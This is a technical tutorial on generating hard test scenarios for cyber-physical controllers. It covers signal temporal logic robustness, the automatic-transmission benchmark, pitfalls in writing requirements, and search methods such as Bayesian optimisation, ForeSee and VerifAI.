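# Generating hard test scenarios for autonomous cyber-physical systems with machine learning and formal verification

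## What is tested, and what learning and verification each contribute

A cyber-physical system is a physical process and the software that senses and controls it, such as a car and its engine electronics, an aircraft and its autopilot, or a heart and a pacemaker. The controller is the part of the software that turns observations into actions, and a system is autonomous if its controller acts without a human. Engineers traditionally designed controllers by hand, but many newer ones are neural networks, which learn from recorded examples or trial and error.

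Software faults in cyber-physical systems have physical effects. *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Krishna and Trivedi, 2015) reports that a premium car has 70 to 100 electronic control units and lists recalls caused by software problems. These included 160,000 Toyota Prius cars that could stall suddenly and nearly 18,000 Jaguars whose drivers might be unable to turn off the cruise control. Timing matters as much as output. For example, an airbag unit has 20 to 30 milliseconds to respond after its sensor detects a severe impact.

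Developers look for faults in a controller by running it in a simulator, a program that computes how the physical process being controlled responds. They choose a scenario (the initial state, the surroundings, any disturbances, and what other people or vehicles do over time), run it, and compare the result with a requirement. A scenario whose run violates the requirement is a counterexample, and the search for one is called falsification. Machine learning can make the search faster. Formal methods, mathematical techniques for specifying and analysing systems, make the requirement exact and sometimes let developers prove that no counterexample exists.

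### A car with an automatic gearbox

A small model of a car with an automatic transmission recurs throughout the research literature. It began as a demonstration for Simulink, a widely used simulation environment, and MathWorks' *Model an Automatic Transmission Controller* describes its parts. A lookup table gives the engine's torque for each combination of throttle and engine speed. A torque converter passes the torque to a four-speed gearbox, which multiplies it by 2.393 in first gear and by 0.677 in fourth. The simulator subtracts drag and braking, computes the acceleration, and integrates it to get the car's speed.

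The controller is the shift logic. Every 40 milliseconds, it uses the current gear and throttle to calculate the speeds at which to shift up or down. In second gear at 25% throttle, for instance, it should shift up above 30 mph. It does so only if the car stays above that speed for a set number of time steps, so that a noisy reading does not cause a needless shift.

Hoxha, Abbas and Fainekos (2015), in *Benchmarks for Temporal Logic Requirements for Automotive Systems*, turned a slightly modified version of the model into a standard test problem, which an annual competition between falsification tools still uses. The inputs are the throttle, from 0 to 100, and the brake, from 0 to 325. The outputs are vehicle speed, engine speed and gear. The car always starts at rest and the model contains no randomness, so a scenario consists only of the throttle and brake signals, which represent the driver's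 actions and determine the outputs.

A signal that varies freely over time has infinitely many values to choose, so a common simplification is to set it at a few moments and interpolate in between. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) set the throttle at seven evenly spaced moments in a 50-second run and the brake at three, which reduces a scenario to a list of ten numbers.

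### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for stating what measured quantities must do within given time limits. Its simplest formulas are inequalities, such as speed ≤ 120. "Not", "and" and "or" combine them as in ordinary logic, and three further operators refer to time:

- always[a,b] φ: the formula φ holds at every moment between a and b seconds from now;
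- eventually[a,b] φ: φ holds at some moment in that window;
- φ until[a,b] ψ: ψ holds at some moment in the window, and φ holds from now up to that moment.

"Until" is the basic operator of the three. "Eventually φ" abbreviates "true until φ", and "always φ" abbreviates "not eventually not φ".

A yes-or-no verdict gives a search little to work with, since a run that barely met the requirement looks the same as one that met it easily. STL therefore has a second reading, in which each formula receives a number called its robustness. A positive number means that the formula holds and a negative one that the run violates it. The size of the number measures how clear the verdict is. Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, define it recursively, writing ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of φ at time t:

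| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| h ≥ 0, for a measured quantity h | h(t) |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| always[a,b] φ | the lowest value of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| eventually[a,b] φ | the highest value of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| φ until[a,b] ψ | for each t′ from t+a to t+b, take the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the lowest ρ(φ, t″) for t″ from t to t′; then take the highest of these results |

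(Strictly, "lowest" and "highest" are the infimum and supremum, which exist even where a signal approaches a value without reaching it.)

For example, the requirement that a car's speed stay at or below 120 mph during the first 20 seconds is written always[0,20] (speed ≤ 120). The inequality is equivalent to 120 − speed ≥ 0, so its robustness at any moment is 120 minus the speed at that moment. "Always" takes the lowest of these values over the 20 seconds, so the robustness of the whole run is 120 minus the peak speed in that window.

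Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compare two scenarios, both without braking. In the first, the throttle is at 100 for its first three settings and at 0 for the other four. The car peaks at 119.6 mph in the first 20 seconds, which gives a robustness of about +0.4. It passes 120 mph shortly afterwards, when the requirement no longer applies. In the second, the throttle stays at 100 throughout. The car reaches 120.2 mph at the 20-second mark, so the robustness is about −0.2 and the scenario is a counterexample. The throttle settings are a little over eight seconds apart, so the two scenarios are identical until almost 17 seconds, and easing off the throttle in the remaining three seconds or so is enough to prevent the violation.

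The same rules handle requirements with conditions. Another requirement on this model is that if engine speed stays at or below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car must not exceed 35 mph in the first four seconds. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so its robustness is the larger of −ρ(A) and ρ(B). If the engine peaks at 2,900 rpm and the car reaches 40 mph within four seconds, ρ(A) is 100 and ρ(B) is −5. The larger of −100 and −5 is −5, so the requirement is violated. If the engine had peaked at 3,200 rpm, −ρ(A) would be +200 and the requirement would hold because its condition was not met.

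Donzé and colleagues state two theorems that justify using this number. The first is that the sign of the robustness gives the correct verdict whenever the robustness is not zero. At zero the verdict can go either way. A car that peaks at exactly 120 mph satisfies "at most 120" and violates "below 120", yet has robustness 0 under both. The second is that if a run satisfies a formula with robustness r, every run whose signals differ from it by less than r at every moment also satisfies the formula. For the near miss above, any speed curve within 0.4 mph of the recorded one is also acceptable. This guarantee covers changes to the recorded signals but not to the inputs. A small change to the throttle may move the speed by more than 0.4 mph, as it does between the two scenarios above.

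Computing robustness adds little to the time a simulation takes. The algorithm of Donzé and colleagues works from the innermost inequalities outwards, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of recorded points. Software libraries now compute robustness routinely. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) presents one that can evaluate a finished recording or a run in progress.

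### Why not prove it, or test at random?

Falsification can be stated as a minimisation problem in which the search varies the scenario to lower the robustness and stops at the first negative value, which is a counterexample. Verification must show that no permitted scenario gives a negative value. A failed falsification does not establish this, because counterexamples may exist that the search missed.

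Proof would be better, but it is hard to obtain, partly for reasons explained by the theory of hybrid automata. A hybrid automaton is a mathematical model with a finite set of modes, such as gears. Within each mode, continuous quantities evolve by differential equations, and conditions on those quantities trigger jumps between modes. The basic safety question, called reachability, is whether the model can ever get from its starting states to a bad one. This question is undecidable for hybrid automata in general, meaning no computer program can answer it correctly for every model and always finish.

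This limit arises even in simple models. Reachability is decidable for timed automata, whose only continuous quantities are clocks. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) proved that adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause, makes it undecidable. They showed that such automata can simulate a two-counter machine, a simple kind of computer, so a general method for deciding reachability would also solve the halting problem. They also identified a decidable class, in which each quantity changes at a rate within fixed limits and takes a fresh value whenever those limits change. A car's speed does not meet the second condition, because it carries over from one gear to the next.

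Undecidability means that no single method works for every model, but a proof may still be possible for a particular one. The speed requirement also covers only 20 seconds, and a time limit sometimes makes the problem decidable. According to *On The Reachability Problem for Recursive Hybrid Automata with One and Two Players* (2014), a time limit does so for automata whose rates stay within fixed bounds, but not for a richer class meant to capture features of Simulink models.

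The more immediate obstacles are practical. The gearbox model has only two continuous state variables, but Hoxha and colleagues explained in 2015 that it was hard for reachability tools because its lookup tables greatly enlarge the space to analyse and its shifts depend on the state, the inputs and elapsed time together. They knew of no algorithm that could verify its requirements. Tools for nonlinear hybrid models have developed since, and the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) describes a verification competition in which five of them took part. But every such tool needs equations, which may be unavailable because the simulator is a large program with no tractable mathematical description or because a supplier keeps its workings secret.

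Neural-network controllers are nonlinear functions with very many parameters, and they often take camera images as input. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026) note that recent efforts to analyse them have succeeded only where the network has a known and convenient structure or few inputs.

Random testing needs none of this, but it misses failures that occupy a small part of the scenario space. In *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), ten runs of uniform random sampling, each with up to 1,500 simulations, found no violation of the 120 mph requirement. For the same car, random sampling found a violation of the engine speed limit in fewer than eight simulations on average.

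This can happen because full throttle exceeds the speed limit by only 0.2 mph, which leaves little room to ease off or brake. As a rough illustration, suppose a violation needs three of the throttle settings to be in the top tenth of their range and two of the brake settings to be in the bottom tenth. One random scenario in 100,000 would meet these conditions, and 15,000 simulations would have about a one-in-seven chance of including at least one.

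How rare such a failure is depends on how the tester samples scenarios. Anyone who knows what a throttle does would try full throttle first, and the language model that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested did the same. Much of the case for learned search rests on this difference between uniform sampling and informed guessing.

### The division of labour

In this kind of testing, learned components propose scenarios or approximate the system. To propose scenarios, a predictor can estimate which untried inputs will have low robustness, an adversary can learn to drive the other cars badly, and a language model can suggest scenarios based on the names of the inputs. To approximate the system, a surrogate model learned from a few runs can replace a simulator that takes hours per run for most of the search.

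Formal methods express the requirement and determine whether each run satisfies it. They can also search a model exhaustively. In model checking, an algorithm takes a formal description of a system and a requirement, examines every behaviour the description allows, and returns one that violates the requirement if any exists. Reachability analysis computes a set containing every state the model can reach and checks whether that set includes any unsafe states.

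Errors in the formal part are more serious than errors in the learned part. A badly wrong predictor wastes simulations and may steer the search away from real failures, but it cannot produce a false alarm as long as the tester runs each proposed scenario on the real target and computes its robustness there. For example, ARIsTEO, one of the tools in the competition, looks for failures on a learned surrogate, repeats each one on the original model, and uses the spurious ones to improve the surrogate. In the formal part, if the formula does not express what the engineers meant, every verdict is about the wrong requirement. And when the conclusion is that no failure exists, there is no failing scenario to rerun, so any inaccuracy in the model carries over into the conclusion.

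### Three strengths of "formal"

Papers in this field use the word "formal" for claims of quite different strength, depending on what the formal step examines.

| Formal step | What it examines | What follows if it finds no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | One recorded run | That run met the requirement |
| Checking a learned model | Every behaviour of an approximation built from runs | The approximation meets the requirement; the system may not |
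| Verifying the system itself | Every behaviour that the system's own equations allow, for stated starting states and inputs | The system meets the requirement, so far as the equations describe it |

Monitoring applies most widely because it needs only runs of the system, not a model of it. It works on a simulator, a component whose internals are secret, and a real car.

FalCAuN, another competition tool, illustrates the middle row. It learns a finite state machine from simulations and checks every behaviour of that machine. Khandait and colleagues report that, for the gearbox model, FalCAuN allowed only three throttle values (0, 50 and 100) and two brake values, set every two seconds. Even an exhaustive search of that machine would therefore leave out a throttle of 75. The organisers' independent check also failed to confirm some of the counterexamples FalCAuN reported on the competition's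 models, partly because the tool evaluates signals at separate moments and can miss what happens between them.

Full verification is practical for some systems. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) presents a reachability method for systems that follow a single set of linear equations. The method correctly solved competition problems with up to 1,000 state variables in under a minute each, giving a proof for the safe cases and a violating run for the unsafe ones. It does not apply to the gearbox model, which includes tables and gear shifts.

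A method's name partly indicates what it can establish. "Falsification", "testing" and "monitoring" refer to individual runs, so a reader may infer that the method proves nothing about scenarios that were not run. The same applies to "runtime verification", even though it contains the word "verification". "Black-box checking", the approach behind FalCAuN, means model checking on a learned model.

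Other names, such as "verification" and "reachability", are only clear from the method itself. Elimelech and colleagues point out that some researchers call falsification "black-box verification". "Reachability" can mean computing reachable states from the system's own equations, as the linear method above does, or from a surrogate learned from simulations, as the falsification tool FReaK does.

The word "formal" in a paper's title is an especially unreliable guide to its method. Zheng, Mok and colleagues (2024) titled their paper *Testing Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Large-Language Models: A Formal Approach*, but for their main experiment they had GPT-4 turn a Texas traffic handbook into driving scenarios, which they ran in a simulator. In these runs, one driving system failed to stop at a stop sign, and another hit the vehicle in front. The paper leaves the formal steps,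 learning a model of the system and generating tests from it, as planned later work.

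## Writing the requirement and bounding the scenarios

Before a search begins, the tester writes a requirement as a formula and decides which scenarios the search may try. Either choice can hide a failure. The formula can have the right meaning but produce robustness values that don't guide the search toward a failure, or it can hold only because the situation it describes never arose. The search also can't find a failure in a scenario it isn't allowed to try.

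### Signals on different scales

Suppose the car with the automatic gearbox must stay below 135 mph and its engine below 4,780 rpm for 30 seconds. The robustness of the combined requirement is the smaller of the two margins. In one run, the car peaks at 100 mph and the engine at 4,500 rpm. The margins are 35 and 280, so the robustness is 35. In another run, the car again peaks at 100 mph but the engine reaches 4,740 rpm. The engine's margin is now only 40, but the robustness is still 35. A search guided by robustness therefore ranks the two runs equally, even though the engine came within 1% of its limit in the second.

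Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the scale problem, because quantities in different units can mask one another. The verdict stays correct, since the robustness still turns negative when a run exceeds either limit, but the masking may prevent the search from finding such a run.

One remedy is to normalise, for example by dividing each margin by its limit. The road-speed margin becomes 0.26 in both runs, while the engine margin falls from 0.059 to 0.008, so the robustness now reflects the change. But the engine then masks the road speed. At 4,500 rpm, the car could peak at 127 mph instead of 100 without changing the robustness.

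Which signal should dominate depends on which limit the car can break, and the tester seldom knows that beforehand. The developers of ForeSee, one of the competition's falsification tools, tried this requirement with the road speed and its limit multiplied by various powers of ten. Breach, a widely used tool that relies on ordinary robustness, did worst with a factor of 100, which put both signals in the thousands, and best with a factor that made the road speed even smaller.

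Another remedy is to redefine robustness so that every part of the formula contributes. *On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramezani, 2022) describes an additive version in which two positive margins x and y joined by "and" combine into 1/(1/x + 1/y). For the two runs above, this gives 31.1 and 18.7. However, if the difference in scale is large enough, the engine margin still barely affects the result. For example, margins of 4,000 and 3,000 rpm would give 34.7 and 34.6.

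A new definition must also give the score the correct sign. In *A General Framework for Robust Quantitative Semantics of Signal Temporal Logic*, Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues give conditions that guarantee this and compare eleven definitions. One replaces the minimum with a smooth approximation, which can give a violating run a positive score. Searches using it found no counterexample on any of five test problems, although all five had one. Another uses the minimum for every operator. It meets the conditions, but its score stayed at zero throughout, so searches using it found no counterexamples either.

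Chen and colleagues also tested six definitions on the 120 mph requirement, giving each definition ten attempts of up to 300 simulations. They found a violation in eight attempts with the standard definition, five with the additive one, and nine with a new mixture of sums and minimums. No definition was best on every problem, and they advise testers to try several.

A tester who knows the system can add guidance by hand. ATheNA, another competition tool, minimises a weighted average of the robustness and a score written by an engineer. For the 120 mph requirement, Khandait and colleagues report a weight of 0.4 on the robustness and 0.6 on a score that favours high throttle and light braking. ATheNA's team reverse-engineered each model to write such scores, which takes effort and is impossible if the supplier keeps the model's workings secret. On the 120 mph requirement, ATheNA found no violation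 in ten attempts when tools could choose their own input shapes. A weighted average can also be negative when the requirement holds, so the tester must still use the robustness alone to decide whether a run failed.

ForeSee avoids comparing margins. Its QB-robustness gives a number to one selected part of the formula and treats the other parts as true or false. If the formula is "A and B" and the tool selects A, the result is A's robustness when B holds and minus infinity when B fails. For "A or B", it is A's robustness when B fails and plus infinity when B holds. In the gearbox example, selecting the engine limit gives 280 for one run and 40 for the other, while selecting the speed limit gives 35 for both.

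The sign is correct whichever part the tool selects, but a poor selection guides the search no better than before. ForeSee tries different selections during the search and favours those that lower the number fastest. In its developers' tests, it had a higher success rate than Breach on 25 of 30 requirements. It did much worse on one requirement that a run could violate only by breaking several difficult parts together, because pursuing any single part was not enough.

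### Signals that change in steps

Some signals take only a few values, and robustness computed from them is flat over large regions. Suppose a car must not reach fourth gear in its first ten seconds. The tester can write this as always[0,10] (gear ≤ 3.5), where the extra half avoids a robustness of exactly zero in third gear. Every run that peaks in third gear then scores 0.5, whether the car was 1 mph or 20 mph short of the next shift, so the score cannot guide the search from such runs toward a violation.

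The competition's gear requirements have the same problem. After shifting into a given gear, the car must stay in it for at least 2.5 seconds. A run in which it stays for 2.6 seconds scores the same as one in which it stays for 20, because at any moment the car is either in that gear or not.

Experiments by Chen and colleagues show that the size of the robustness value helps little on the gear requirements. They tested a definition that scores every inequality as +100 or −100, which amounts to true or false. Searches using it failed in all ten attempts on the 120 mph requirement but succeeded every time on the gear requirements, and they needed fewer simulations than standard robustness for three of the four gears. For first gear, they took 8 simulations on average, compared with 34 for standard robustness.

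One remedy is to measure margins in time as well as in value, so that a stay of 2.6 seconds counts as 0.1 seconds from a violation. Another is to replace the gear with the continuous quantity that determines it, such as the gap between the car's speed and the shift threshold. The second remedy requires access to the controller's internals, so the system can no longer be treated as a black box.

ATheNA's team used only handwritten scores for first and fourth gear, giving robustness no weight. The first-gear score steered the first three throttle settings towards 35, 0 and 50 and favoured heavy braking. According to Khandait and colleagues, searching with this score found a violation in five of ten attempts, compared with one for random sampling. Searching with the fourth-gear score found no violations, while random sampling succeeded in three attempts.

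Plateaus also occur with continuous signals. Ramezani simulated a car with adaptive cruise control that had to keep a safe distance from the car in front for 30 seconds, and tried 400 combinations of two successive accelerations for the leading car. When that car accelerated hard and then barely slowed, the gap widened throughout the run. The margin was therefore smallest at the start, before either acceleration had any effect, so all such runs had the same robustness. A definition of robustness that took every moment into account did vary across these runs, but where the leading car accelerated only gently, the slope of this robustness did not lead towards the failures.

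### Conditions that never occur

A requirement of the form "if A then B" holds vacuously when A is false. Every run in a test campaign can satisfy the requirement this way without anyone noticing.

This can happen with one of the competition's models, a controller for an engine's air-fuel mixture. The mixture's deviation from its target must stay below 0.008 from one to five seconds after a sudden throttle movement. The formula defines a sudden rise as the throttle angle going from below 8.8 degrees to above 40 degrees within 0.05 seconds. The tester sets the throttle every five seconds, to any angle from 0 to 61.2 degrees.

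If straight lines join the throttle settings, the throttle can move at most 61.2 degrees in five seconds, or about 0.6 degrees in 0.05 seconds. A sudden rise needs more than 31 degrees in that time, so neither a sudden rise nor a sudden fall can happen, and every run would satisfy the requirement however bad the controller. The competition rules prevent this by holding each setting constant until the next, which lets the throttle jump.

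Even where the condition can occur, testers may have to steer the search towards it. Ramezani describes an additive definition that multiplies the condition's robustness by a constant, so that the search first looks for scenarios that make the condition true and then for ones that also break the consequence. The tester has to choose this constant arbitrarily. The method in *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) instead skips regions of the scenario space where the condition is false. With any method, testers can report the number of runs in which the condition occurred alongside the result.

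### From pedal movements to a list of numbers

*Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions* (2022) sets out three choices a tester makes to reduce a pedal's movement to a short list of numbers: the number of control points (the moments at which the tester sets the signal), the range of values at each, and the interpolation between them.

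Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used seven throttle points and three brake points, which define a ten-dimensional box in which each position is one scenario. *Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators (Extended Report)* (2025) also uses ten numbers for the gearbox model, but splits them into five throttle and five brake settings, each held for six seconds.

These two boxes have the same dimension but contain different behaviour. Three brake points spread evenly over 50 seconds are 25 seconds apart. If straight lines join them, the shortest possible press lasts 25 seconds, so the scenario space excludes a driver who brakes briefly for a corner. Settings held for six seconds allow a six-second press, but not a gradual one.

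Ramezani lists several other ways to build a signal:

- A smooth curve can join the control points instead of straight lines or steps.
- The times at which a signal changes can be parameters too. For the gearbox, three throttle values with two switching times and two brake values with one switching time make eight numbers.
- A pulse generator needs five numbers (period, base, amplitude, delay and width) and can represent a driver who pumps the pedal throughout the run. Steps would need two settings for every press.
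- A sine generator also needs five numbers and suits faults that appear when an input oscillates.

More control points allow more behaviour but make the search harder. If each number could take only ten values, a ten-dimensional box would contain 10 billion scenarios. With 20 control points for each pedal, which Ramezani also used, the box would have 40 dimensions and contain 10^40 scenarios.

A sensible compromise is to start with simple signals and add detail. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018) builds on the observation that coarse signals either solve typical falsification problems immediately or need only small changes. For the gearbox, *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) reports that constant inputs easily break the requirements. However, both findings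 concern benchmark problems. A search that holds the pedals constant would not find a failure that depends on a quick sequence of movements, no matter how long it ran.

The box may also contain scenarios that the tester wants to exclude. For example, the competition lets a tool press both pedals at once, which a tester may consider unrealistic. *Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification* (2020) writes such limits as formulas, such as always[0,30] (throttle = 0 or brake = 0), and penalises scenarios that break them. Random points in the box almost never satisfy this formula, because one pedal must be at exactly zero at every moment, so making the constraint the "if" part of the requirement would bring back the vacuity problem. A single pedal parameter, with negative values for braking and positive values for throttle, is a simpler way to enforce this particular constraint.

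### Systems that see their surroundings

Control points suit the gearbox because the driver's pedal movements do not depend on what the gearbox does. But the images a self-driving car's camera records depend on how the car has steered up to that point, so a tester cannot choose them in advance.

Elimelech and colleagues argue that the test input should be an environment, meaning a description of everything outside the system that can affect the system or whether it meets the requirement during the run. The simulator then generates the camera images as the car moves. One environment may contain two parked cars and a pedestrian, while another contains twelve parked cars and a cyclist. Most search methods expect a fixed number of continuous parameters, so they must be adapted to handle such descriptions.

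Scenic is a programming language for describing scenarios. Suppose the car under test approaches a crossroads as another car arrives from the right. The tester could specify that the other car starts 20 to 60 metres from the junction, travels at 5 to 15 metres per second, and is equally likely to turn or go straight. The tester can also give the other car a behaviour that makes it react during the run, for instance by braking if a pedestrian steps out. These statements define a probability distribution, and each draw gives one concrete scenario.

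The tester can add hard constraints with the keyword "require", for example that the two cars must start at least 15 metres apart. Scenic discards any draw that breaks a constraint and draws again. Constraints need the same care as the requirement, because a constraint that is slightly too strict removes real situations without warning.

VerifAI is a toolkit that uses Scenic programs for falsification. It samples a scenario, runs it in a simulator such as CARLA, and evaluates the requirement on the result (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*). Its active samplers use earlier results to choose later scenarios.

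A driving system usually has to meet several requirements, some more important than others. VerifAI accepts a rulebook, which is a graph with arrows from more important requirements to less important ones. Suppose one run ends in a collision and another only crosses a lane marking. If the rulebook ranks collisions higher, the sampler uses the collision to guide later samples and drops the lane violation. If the rulebook does not rank the two, the sampler keeps both.

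Viswanadha and colleagues tested this at a four-way junction with five other cars. The car under test had to stay at least five metres from each, which made five requirements. With a rulebook that ranked the requirements, VerifAI found a run that broke four of them, and one that broke all five when it ran five simulators in parallel. Without a ranking, it found runs that broke at most three, or four with the parallel simulators.

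They also merged the five requirements into one, which a run violated only by coming too close to every car. A different sampler found no counterexample to it. Masking is a plausible explanation. The formula's robustness is the largest of the five margins, so getting closer to four cars doesn't change it while the fifth is far away. But the change of sampler may also have contributed.

### Checks for a second person

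Someone who did not write the specification can check much of it without understanding the search method.

1. **Compare the formula with judgement.** Take a few runs that an engineer would clearly accept or reject and see whether the sign of the robustness agrees. The five-metre rule above applies to the distance between the vehicles' centres. Cars driving normally side by side in lanes 3.5 metres wide would break it.
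2. **Look just outside the time limits.** Ask whether the authors meant to accept runs like the near miss described earlier, which breaks the speed limit just after the window closes.
3. **Count how often each condition occurred.** If the "if" part was never true, the absence of violations says nothing about the "then" part.
4. **Record which part of the formula determined the robustness in each run.** If it was always the same part, that part may be masking the others. If hundreds of runs share one value, the search was probably on a plateau.
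5. **Try to reproduce a known dangerous manoeuvre.** Take one from an incident report and look for parameter values that produce it. If there are none, the scenario space is too small.
6. **Make the requirement easier to break.** Lower the speed limit from 120 to 100 mph, for example, and repeat the search. If it still finds nothing, even though full throttle takes the car past 100 mph, the fault lies in the test setup.

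## Searching with the simulator, guided by predictions or a language model

Once the requirement and the scenario space are fixed, a test method still has to choose which scenario to run next. The methods below run the real simulator at every step and use earlier results or general knowledge only to make that choice.

### Uniform random sampling

Uniform random sampling ignores earlier results and picks each scenario parameter at random from its range, with all values equally likely. If counterexamples fill a fraction p of the scenario space, finding one takes 1/p simulations on average, however many dimensions the space has. If p is one in a thousand, the average is 1,000 simulations, and a search that stops after 1,500 finds nothing 22% of the time. No simulation depends on another, so 100 computers can finish the search almost 100 times faster than one.

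The shape of the inputs can matter more than the search method. When tools chose their own input shapes, random sampling found a violation of the first-gear requirement in only one of ten attempts. Khandait and colleagues report that it found one in all ten attempts, after an average of 20.5 simulations, when each pedal setting had to last at least five seconds.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the runs so far and uses it to choose the next one. The usual model is a Gaussian process, which gives every untried scenario a predicted robustness and a standard deviation. It assumes that similar scenarios have similar robustness. The kernel function, k(x, x′), sets how quickly the similarity in robustness fades as scenarios x and x′ get further apart.

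Let m be the robustness expected before any runs, y the list of measured values, K the table of kernel values between the scenarios already run, and k the list of kernel values between those scenarios and a new one, x. The prediction for x is then a normal distribution with

- mean = m + kᵀK⁻¹(y − m)
- variance = k(x, x) − kᵀK⁻¹k

The mean leans towards the results of nearby runs, and the variance shrinks close to them.

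For a small example, take the 120 mph requirement and suppose the driver never brakes and holds the throttle at one level, so that a scenario is a single number. Two runs, with invented results, gave a robustness of 45 at 40% throttle and 15 at 80%. With m = 30 and k(x, x′) = 400 · exp(−(x − x′)²/3,200), the predictions are:

| Throttle | Predicted robustness | Standard deviation | Chance of a negative value |
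|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.0 | 14.8 | 0.06% |
| 60% | 30.0 | 3.5 | almost 0 |
| 90% | 10.5 | 3.7 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 8.7 | 7.8 | 13% |

The predictions for 90% and 100% throttle are close, but 100% is further from any completed run. Its prediction is less certain, so the estimated probability of a violation is much higher.

An acquisition rule uses these predictions to choose the next scenario to simulate. The method in *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems* spreads candidates evenly over the scenario space, computes each one's chance of a negative robustness, and draws one at random in proportion to those chances. In this example, it would pick full throttle about 98% of the time. The simulator would then return a robustness of about −0.2, so full throttle is a counterexample. If the robustness were positive, the method would add the result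 to the data, refit the model and draw again.

Many other acquisition rules are designed to minimize robustness. Falsification requires only a negative value, so a rule based on the probability that robustness is below zero suits the task more directly.

The same method starts with constant inputs, adds control points only when the search fails, and lets their times vary. In one toy problem, a violation requires the input to jump from a low value to a high one between 0.51 and 0.55 seconds. The search needs at least nine evenly spaced control points before one falls in that interval, but a single switch is enough if its time can vary.

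Bayesian optimisation works poorly when its assumption of similarity fails. Elimelech and colleagues note that its performance can drop sharply on complex requirements, whose robustness is less smooth. The gear requirements are an extreme case because their robustness is flat. Bayesian optimisation also struggles in high dimensions, where almost every candidate is far from every completed run, so the model predicts something close to m everywhere and gives little guidance.

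### Many requirements in one search

One simulation of the gearbox produces a robustness value for each of its ten competition requirements, so searching for each violation separately wastes information. ConBO-LS, a form of Bayesian optimisation in the toolbox Ψ-TaLiRo, searches for all the violations together. It models how the requirements depend on one another and concentrates on a subset that looks promising. When a run violates a requirement, ConBO-LS drops that requirement and continues with the rest. With only one requirement, it becomes ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

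In the competition, ConBO-LS was limited to 1,500 simulations for a whole model, but other tools could run 1,500 for each requirement. With pedal settings held for at least five seconds, it found a violation of the 120 mph requirement in five of ten attempts, after 1,132 simulations on average, while random sampling never found one.

ConBO-LS's results on easier requirements are weaker evidence about how much prediction helps, because it begins with 100 sampled scenarios before it uses its model. It breaks the first-gear requirement after 10 simulations on average, usually before the model has been used.

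*Unified Search for Multi Requirement Falsification for Cyber Physical Systems* (2025) also evaluates all requirements on every run, but it proposes scenarios with a generative adversarial network, a neural network that learns to produce new examples.

### Choosing a part of the formula to attack

ForeSee uses Monte Carlo tree search to select the part of the formula that its QB-robustness scores. The search repeatedly tries branches of a tree and returns more often to those that did well. The root is the whole formula, each "and" or "or" splits into branches for its parts, and a path to the bottom of the tree determines which part is scored. ForeSee then runs ten rounds of CMA-ES, an evolutionary optimiser that samples a batch of scenarios from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and stretches the distribution towards the best ones.

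ForeSee chooses branches using UCB1, which adds a bonus for branches the search has rarely tried. In its standard form, UCB1 scores a branch as its average reward plus c√(2 ln N / n), where N is the number of visits to the parent and n is the number of visits to the branch. ForeSee sets c to 0.2.

Suppose the formula limits both engine speed and road speed. After ten visits, the engine branch has an average reward of 0.6 from eight visits, and the road-speed branch has 0.5 from two. Adding their bonuses of 0.15 and 0.30 gives totals of 0.75 and 0.80, so ForeSee tries road speed next.

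In the competition, ForeSee broke the 120 mph requirement in eight of ten attempts, after 473 simulations on average. That formula has only one inequality, so the tree offers no choice and the success is due to CMA-ES. The tree can help with conditional requirements, such as a variant of the earlier 35 mph requirement that instead limits speed to 50 mph for the first eight seconds. ForeSee needed 252 simulations on average to break this variant, compared with 472 for random sampling.

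### Changing the surroundings a little at a time

Bayesian optimisation and CMA-ES search over a fixed-length list of numbers, and a varying collection of obstacles does not easily fit that format. Simulating a car from the start for every small change to the obstacles also repeats a lot of work.

Elimelech and colleagues address both problems with an approach they call meta-planning, which borrows from robot motion planning. A motion planner grows a tree of positions that a robot can reach. In meta-planning, each node of the tree is a complete test: an environment, the path the car took through it, and everything its sensor recorded. The version that did best in their experiment repeats four steps:

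1. Pick a node. In 80% of iterations, this is the one in which the car came closest to a collision. In the rest, the search draws a random layout of obstacles and picks the node whose layout is most similar.
2. Move a random selection of that node's obstacles by random amounts.
3. Simulate again, starting from the moment when the car could first have sensed the change.
4. Stop if the car fails. Otherwise, add the new test to the tree.

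To find the starting moment in step 3, the search goes through the car's recorded positions, generates the sensor image for each one in the new layout, and compares it with the old image. Until the first difference, the controller receives the same inputs and so acts the same way. This comparison doesn't run the controller or the physics, so it takes less computation than a simulation.

The saving requires a simulator that can resume from an earlier state and a change that is visible only from nearby. Moving a parked car is such a change, but reshaping the road is not.

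*Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* describes a similar way to reduce simulation for pedal signals. A search can store the simulator's state at the end of a partial input and try different endings from there, without simulating the beginning again.

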